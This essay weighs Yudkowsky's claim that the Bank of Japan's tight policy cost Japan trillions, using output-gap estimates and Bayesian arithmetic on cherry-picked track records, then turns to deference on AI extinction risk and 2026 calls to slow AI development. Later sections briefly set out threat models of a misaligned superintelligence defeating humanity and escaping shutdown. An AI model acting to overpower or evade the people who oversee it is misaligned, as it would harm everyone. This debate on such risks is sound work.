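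Research from outside the bank is much less precise. *わが国の非伝統的金融政策の効果*, by the university economists Aoki and Ueda (2025), surveys studies of the bank's bond purchases. For purchases equal to a 10% rise in commercial banks' deposits at the central bank, the estimated effect on output ranged from statistically insignificant to an increase of about 3%. The top of that range can't apply to the whole programme, because the bank planned to nearly quadruple those deposits in two years. At 3% for every 10%, that would imply an increase in output of more than 40%. Aoki and Ueda stress how hard it is to separate the effect of monetary policy from everything else happening at the time.

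The review is only a qualified defence of Kuroda. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) report in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the bank conceded the easing had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2%. Governor Ueda said that the overall effect so far appeared positive but could become worse if new side effects emerged. Economists consulted by The Japan Times (2024) thought the bank had neglected the side effects, including looser control of public spending and delays in restructuring weak industries.

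### Productivity as the rival explanation

Kiuchi (2025), who sat on the bank's policy board when Kuroda's programme began, doubts that anyone can add up its costs and benefits, because many of the costs appear only years later. He thinks the underlying problem was slow productivity growth, which had pushed interest rates close to zero and which a central bank can't fix.

The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott gave the best-known version of this explanation. They put Japan's slower productivity growth in the 1990s and its shorter working week into a standard model of economic growth, which produced a slump much like the real one without a shortage of money. An economist who commented on Barnett's critique took a similar view, blaming lifetime employment, a lack of new companies, and labour productivity that had been the lowest in the G7 for over 50 years. If this is right, Japan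 mainly needed reforms to its companies and labour market, and Yudkowsky's friend John was right to ask about other causes.

Productivity seems to explain part of the gap with other rich countries. Hausman and Wieland find that from 1992 to 2007, output per working-age person grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly in Japan than in the United States, and productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) grew 0.3 points more slowly. These differences are smaller than the phrase "lost decades" suggests, so there is less lost growth to explain.

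But productivity figures don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. Many Japanese employers keep their workers through a slump, so when customers stop buying, the same staff produce less and measured productivity falls. Weak demand can also do lasting damage. Ueda says that years of deflation led companies to cut costs and hold back research and investment, which hurt long-term growth. *Assessing the Long-Term Impact of Monetary Policy* (Haba, Ito and colleagues, 2024) looked for such lasting effects in 25 years of data and found no statistically significant link, positive or negative, between monetary easing and either productivity or the economy's capacity to produce.

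Slow productivity growth is also a poor explanation for falling prices, since prices would normally rise in an economy that struggles to produce goods. Both explanations can be true, however, because slow productivity growth may be one reason monetary policy was too tight. Poor growth prospects discourage investment, and weak investment, like ageing, lowers the interest rate that would balance the economy.

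### How long it takes to lose a trillion dollars

With Japan's GDP at about 5 trillion dollars, a 2% shortfall costs 100 billion dollars a year. At that rate, losing Yudkowsky's "trillions", meaning at least two trillion dollars, would take at least twenty years.

The loss depends on the output gap, the difference between what Japan produced and what it could have produced with its workers and factories fully employed. Estimates of this gap vary widely. For 2013, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put actual output 0.9% below potential, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put it slightly above. Hausman and Wieland argue that such estimates wrongly count a long slump as a permanent loss of capacity. One of their alternatives uses Krugman's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of unemployment in Japan goes with about six points of lost output. Unemployment was 4.0%,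 so if 2.5% is normal, the gap was 6 × (4.0 − 2.5) = 9%. Their other methods gave 4.6% and 10%.

| Assumed shortfall | Share of GDP | Loss per year | Years to lose $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF output gap for 2013 | 0.9% | $45 billion | 44 |
| Measured effect of the easing | 1.3–1.8% | $65–90 billion | 22–31 |
| Alternative output gaps for 2013 | 4.5–10% | $225–500 billion | 4–9 |

The easing was one of the largest monetary experiments in history. At the rate the bank's staff estimated, it gained Japan between $700 billion and $900 billion in its first ten years.

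A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly say that the bank got only halfway, so the measured gain understates what the old policy cost. Doubling the gain gives 1.3 to 1.8 trillion dollars over a decade. The cost would be comfortably in the "trillions" only if the larger output gaps had lasted for years and had mostly monetary causes. The 2013 gap partly reflects the 2008 crisis. The theory also makes a very long gap harder to believe, because wages and prices should eventually adjust. The claim is possible, but Japan's economic record after 2013 doesn't demonstrate it.

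### Inflation since 2022

Japan eventually got the inflation its central bank had sought, and the bank has been raising interest rates. Consumer prices excluding fresh food were rising by 4% a year in December 2022 and January 2023, and in early 2025 the Bank of Japan noted that inflation had been above 2% for nearly three years. The bank ended its negative interest rate in March 2024, and its rate reached 0.5% in January 2025 and 1.25% by October 2026. *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 all nine board members agreed that underlying inflation had reached a level generally consistent with the 2% target. One of them wanted to raise the rate to 1.5% immediately. A month later the governor said that the bank would consider a rise in December, according to *BOJ to Weigh Further Rate Hikes Including in Dec* (2026).

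Kuroda had promised 2% inflation in about two years, and it took more than thirteen. The inflation had causes besides the Bank of Japan's easing, so it doesn't show that the bloggers were right. Import prices soared after the pandemic, the yen fell as other countries raised their interest rates, and Japan was running short of workers. Himino calls the import shock a catalyst that finally got companies to raise prices and wages. Kiuchi argued in early 2025 that price rises of this kind differ from those that come from strong demand at home.

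Monetary policy probably still played a part. The bank kept its rate low while expected inflation rose, so real short-term interest rates in 2024 were well below their level for most of Kuroda's programme. Sumner's school would call that looser policy, even though the bank was raising its official rate.

But recent years can't show how much output Japan lost before 2013, whatever caused the inflation. By 2022 Japanese employers couldn't find enough workers, so the extra spending was likely to raise mostly prices rather than output, even if the old policy had been disastrous.

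## What one case shows about the person judging

Even if Yudkowsky was entirely right about the Bank of Japan, readers would still have to decide how far to trust him on the next question. As Bayesian Investor pointed out in 2017, if the average voter could easily see how to fix an institution, someone would probably have fixed it already, so people who claim to see a fix need decent evidence that their judgement is above average. A correct call about Japan is evidence of this, but how much it counts depends on how the reader heard about it.

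### How much one success is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the people who argue about public policy are good judges, who are right 80% of the time. The other 80% are ordinary judges, who are right half the time. You pick one of somebody's past calls at random, and it turns out to be right. The chance that this person is a good judge is now

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%

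Now suppose the person has made ten calls and chooses which one to tell you about. An ordinary judge gets all ten wrong only once in 1,024 times. Nearly everyone therefore has a success to report, so hearing about one barely changes the odds that this person judges better than most.

| What you learn | Chance that the person is a good judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One call, picked at random, was right | 29% |
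| One call, picked by the person from ten, was right | 20.02% |
| Five of all ten calls were right | 3% |
| Eight of all ten calls were right | 63% |

Yudkowsky cherry-picked his example, and governments had already filtered the candidates, since they try only the most respectable of an outsider's proposals. Even a success chosen at random is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement. Suppose ordinary judges are right about respectable proposals 70% of the time, and good judges still 80%. One success then raises the probability that someone is a good judge from 20% to only 22%.

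A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* imagines someone with 50 policy ideas. Governments try ten and eight work, which looks impressive, but any expert could have seen that 30 of the 50 were terrible. Another commenter replies that this person would still be very useful, because they could ask experts which ideas were terrible and drop those. Even if the experts also wrongly rejected ten good ideas, the remaining ten would include the eight that worked. This is a good defence of having unusual ideas, but it relies on experts to filter them, which is roughly what advocates of modesty recommend.

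A third commenter suggested conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on Japan's GDP if the bank adopts a policy and, separately, on its GDP if the bank doesn't. Such markets would at least record everyone's forecasts beforehand. But they normally cancel bets on the course the bank doesn't take, so forecasts about untried policies would not be scored.

People seldom open a book with a story about trusting their own judgement when it ended badly, but one of Barnett's readers had such a story. This reader was once convinced by modern monetary theory, which holds that government deficits determine inflation and that central bank operations have no effect on it. The reader felt sure that everybody else was wrong about macroeconomics, and reckons that the belief cost tens of millions of dollars.

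### What Barnett's correction implies

Barnett found no clear break in Japan's real GDP in 2013, which makes the success itself doubtful. He thinks the error undermines a significant part of Yudkowsky's thesis, because the Bank of Japan example is one of the book's two main anecdotes about knowing better than experts, and Yudkowsky keeps returning to it.

Some of his readers thought this missed the point. One argued that the book's thesis is about incentives, and that it stands without the Bank of Japan example, which only illustrates it. Barnett largely agreed, and said he still accepts most of the book's main claims. He thinks the error damages a narrower claim, that a sophisticated reader can find a blogger's analysis decisive without much self-doubt. Yudkowsky presumably searched his memory for times when he had known better than the experts, and he put this one first. If it doesn't hold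 up, such times may be rarer than he believes.

Barnett's inference is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's failure to check the data seems to reveal more about his judgement than his choice of example does. By 2017 he had four years of Japanese data, yet he reported one year's growth and a trend that didn't exist. Another reader compared this to marking a conditional prediction "true" when its condition, money loose enough to restore inflation, had never been met. A more sympathetic reader thought Yudkowsky was mostly right but had exaggerated the measurable effect, and admitted doing much the same when trying to make a point. This reader said it is hard to find examples that are true, compelling and easy to measure.

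Another criticism is that Yudkowsky chose the right expert but relied on the wrong evidence. Sumner's theory is about nominal GDP, so one commenter argued that the new policy should be judged by whether it raised nominal GDP, which it did. On this view, Yudkowsky misread Sumner and got lucky. Oddly, the commenter thought this strengthened the case against modesty, since even a confused outsider had done better than the bank's old leadership. Someone else replied that beating the experts once means little if you can't do it reliably.

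The charge of misreading is probably too harsh. The dialogue that Sumner praised recommends a nominal GDP target, and Sumner himself expects a temporary gain in real output, so real GDP was relevant. The commenter's test is too easy, because faster nominal growth shows that the bank could increase spending, while Yudkowsky's claim was that Japan had lost trillions of dollars of real wealth. Barnett makes the more useful point that a layman needs both to find the right blogger and to understand what the blogger's theory predicts, which are separate skills.

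### Yudkowsky's other calls

The book reports several of Yudkowsky's other judgements, many of which turned out badly. John already knew that Yudkowsky had endorsed the theories of Gary Taubes, a journalist who blames obesity mainly on carbohydrates. Yudkowsky now lists this among the contrarian claims on which he was "badly wrong". John also won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

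Yudkowsky lost another bet, on the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted decades before they found it. When experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. He doubted that theorists could predict a new kind of particle with more than 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. If the particle was equally likely to have any of the possible masses, searching nine tenths of them without success would cut those odds to 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%, so the bet was slightly favourable. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining tenth.

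His method here was uncomfortably close to the one he used for Japan. He had read diatribes against string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, and concluded that the field as a whole might not be very reliable. He says losing the bet taught him to trust physicists more about things like dark matter. He advises readers to bet real money on everything because it helps them learn.

Yudkowsky's record on medical questions is mixed. The bright lights helped his wife, and he cured his own dandruff with an imported antifungal shampoo, eight years after a dermatologist had diagnosed eczema. But a diet drink that he spent weeks researching and months adjusting didn't keep his weight down, and he once feared that a girlfriend was having a stroke when she was having her first migraine. He concludes that he should trust neither his doctor nor himself without checking.

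He deserves credit for reporting these failures. They aren't a fair sample either, since he chose them for the lessons they taught. But someone else settled both bets, which he lost, while he judged the Japanese success himself.

### Garfinkel's list of failures

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) looked for failures in Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. He argues that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

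Yudkowsky's clearest examples are old. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and was virtually certain that people would misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, without much computing power, writing an AI that would then rewrite itself. He thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel notes that both have been central to AI progress since.

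Garfinkel says his own examples are cherry-picked too, so similar arithmetic applies to the failures he chose. A good judge who makes ten calls has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong, so hearing about one chosen failure should lower the 20% only to about 18%.

Garfinkel later said he had used the first examples that came to mind. He had considered presenting each one as the main belief behind Yudkowsky's work at that stage of his career, which would have made them much stronger evidence, but decided he couldn't defend that claim. He also conceded that he had done little to support his overall conclusion about deference.

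He still thinks the nanotechnology prediction is relevant. When some readers compared it to a silly school essay, he answered that very few people of that age conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and start an organisation to prevent it. The prediction also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) also mentions the prediction, and the reviewer adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The review gives 2010 as the deadline for humanity's destruction, but Yudkowsky's date was for the technology.

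Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that developing new ideas is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that for people who do it "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thinks cautious researchers have fewer mistakes on record partly because they have made few big claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that having important ideas first doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. The first person to take up an idea may be attached to it, or may have accepted it early because they are too easily convinced.

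How much this matters depends on what someone is deciding. Ngo gives the example of a research organisation that is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky might put the chance of that at 90% and Ngo at 10%. If you cut Yudkowsky's figure to 45% for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight, you get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 20%. That is about twice Ngo's figure, and he thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about funding such research.

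Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed, using the example of work to stop a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. That work matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in one case in two if the chance is 50%. Shah seems right about choices between different dangers, where a donor who adopts Yudkowsky's number will choose very differently from one who adopts only his general concern. Ngo's approach works better for deciding whose arguments to read.

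### Would a forecasting tournament settle it?

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested a more direct test. When Yudkowsky published his chapter against modesty, Wiblin asked whether he had considered entering one of the forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to try to qualify as a "superforecaster", one of the small group with the best records. Wiblin thought Yudkowsky's advice fitted badly with Philip Tetlock's research on these tournaments, which had found that a careful combination of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual.

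One person replied that superforecasters are a problem for modesty, since they can know that their judgement is unusually good. Wiblin didn't accept this, because no modest theory says that everyone's judgement is equally good. Tetlock had told him that other people's forecasts were roughly 10 to 30 times less useful than superforecasters', so a superforecaster can ignore most of them and still be modest. The same person said that Yudkowsky needn't be a superforecaster to be right about how to reason. Wiblin granted that this was possible, but wondered how Yudkowsky could then have got strong evidence that his methods work.

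Wiblin also suggested that immodest people may improve the combined forecast by hunting for errors, yet still be less accurate than it. Similarly, active share traders make prices more accurate but lose money as a group. If Wiblin's suggestion is right, a community could benefit from people like Yudkowsky without its members adopting his level of confidence.

In a later, blunter exchange on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, a critic argued that anyone who claims to forecast better than others but makes no forecasts that others can score deserves strong suspicion. A defender answered that Yudkowsky already had a good track record, because he was decades ahead in worrying about AI. The critic compared this to Elon Musk, who has achieved an enormous amount but is famously unreliable at predicting dates.

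Forecasting tournaments have limits too, especially on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The superforecasters' good record on elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to AI, which is a reason to doubt that a good call on monetary policy would.

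### From the Bank of Japan to AI

Yudkowsky himself makes the link to AI in the book's opening pages, where he recalls "the dark days before 2015", when researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that remain safe as they become more powerful. He asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise be doing it. In the book's supplement, *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation set in 2010, he uses his AI work and his Harry Potter fan fiction as further case studies.

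He explains the neglect much as he explains the bank's behaviour. Academics must publish often to keep their jobs, which discourages long and risky projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, is funded by donations, so it does not have to publish in journals. AI companies and governments have since taken up alignment research, so the lack of academic interest was a poor guide to whether the subject deserved attention. But this supports only his claim that people were neglecting the problem, which they could have done whether the chance of disaster was 5% or 99%.

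The claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is much harder to judge than the claim about Japan. Krugman and Bernanke had set out the case against the bank years before Yudkowsky read about it, so he only had to choose a side. On AI he developed many of the arguments himself, and he says that kind of work succeeds at most a couple of times in a lifetime. He wasn't entirely alone, since Bostrom saw the importance of alignment three years before he did.

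Feedback is also much worse, because nobody can check a prediction of extinction until it is too late. Japanese share prices responded to Kuroda's announcement the same day, and even then economists still couldn't agree on the results ten years later. People can check predictions about how fast AI will improve, and Yudkowsky lost the one such bet that the book mentions because he expected slower progress. That loss counts against his forecasting, but AI improving faster than he expected should hardly reassure anyone about the danger.

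Mistakes about AI would also be harder to undo. A central bank can take back surplus money, but people might get no second chance with a hostile AI more intelligent than they are. If they paused AI development unnecessarily, they could restart it, though they would lose whatever benefits the pause had delayed. Caution is therefore worthwhile even if disaster is far from certain, so a reader can support strong precautions without trusting Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk.

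### Reviewers of the 2025 book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer Bayesian Investor recommends reading it with science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule in mind that distinguished elderly scientists are almost always right when they call something possible and probably wrong when they call it impossible. Bayesian Investor takes the book's warnings seriously but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident in dismissing some ways of making AI safe.

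A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog also found the authors overconfident, and put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut it down after a near miss, and 20% that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%. He still considers that risk appalling.

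In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects that this method can make almost anything look likely or unlikely. A guess that feels cautious, such as a 99% chance that humanity survives superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

Harms also says that Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers of the book to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, not to be 90% sure of it. The two are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions without finding any. Harms thinks it would be a mistake for a lay reader to finish this one short book as pessimistic as they are. So even Harms, a colleague who shares their pessimism, doesn't want the public to adopt it on their authority. This seems right, because a reader can assess the arguments but can't inspect all those failed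 attempts.

Readers who would rather defer to experts have to decide which ones. Harms described his opponent as more confident that things will be fine than the average expert. A commenter on Harms's post disputed this, citing a survey of thousands of AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%, and expert forecasters who put it below 1%. The forecasters' lower figure deserves less weight than their general record would suggest, because superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress. The survey's median is also little guide to how widely experts disagree, and half of those surveyed gave 5% or more.

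### Expert dissent in 2026

By late 2026, many of the people warning about AI were also building it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

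A layman who thinks AI development is going dangerously fast is now in much the same position as Yudkowsky was on Japan, siding with eminent critics against existing policy. These critics also know the technology from working on it. They may have commercial reasons to favour rules that their own companies can meet, but slowing down would cost those companies money too.

Amodei and the letter support only part of what Yudkowsky believes, just as Krugman and Bernanke supported his claim that the Bank of Japan's policy was too tight but not his claim that it had cost Japan trillions. Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a general pause, while MIRI's greatest hope, according to Harms, is a global ban that would give alignment research time to catch up. Someone who agrees with MIRI that extinction is almost certain without such a ban can't cite Amodei or the letter for that view.
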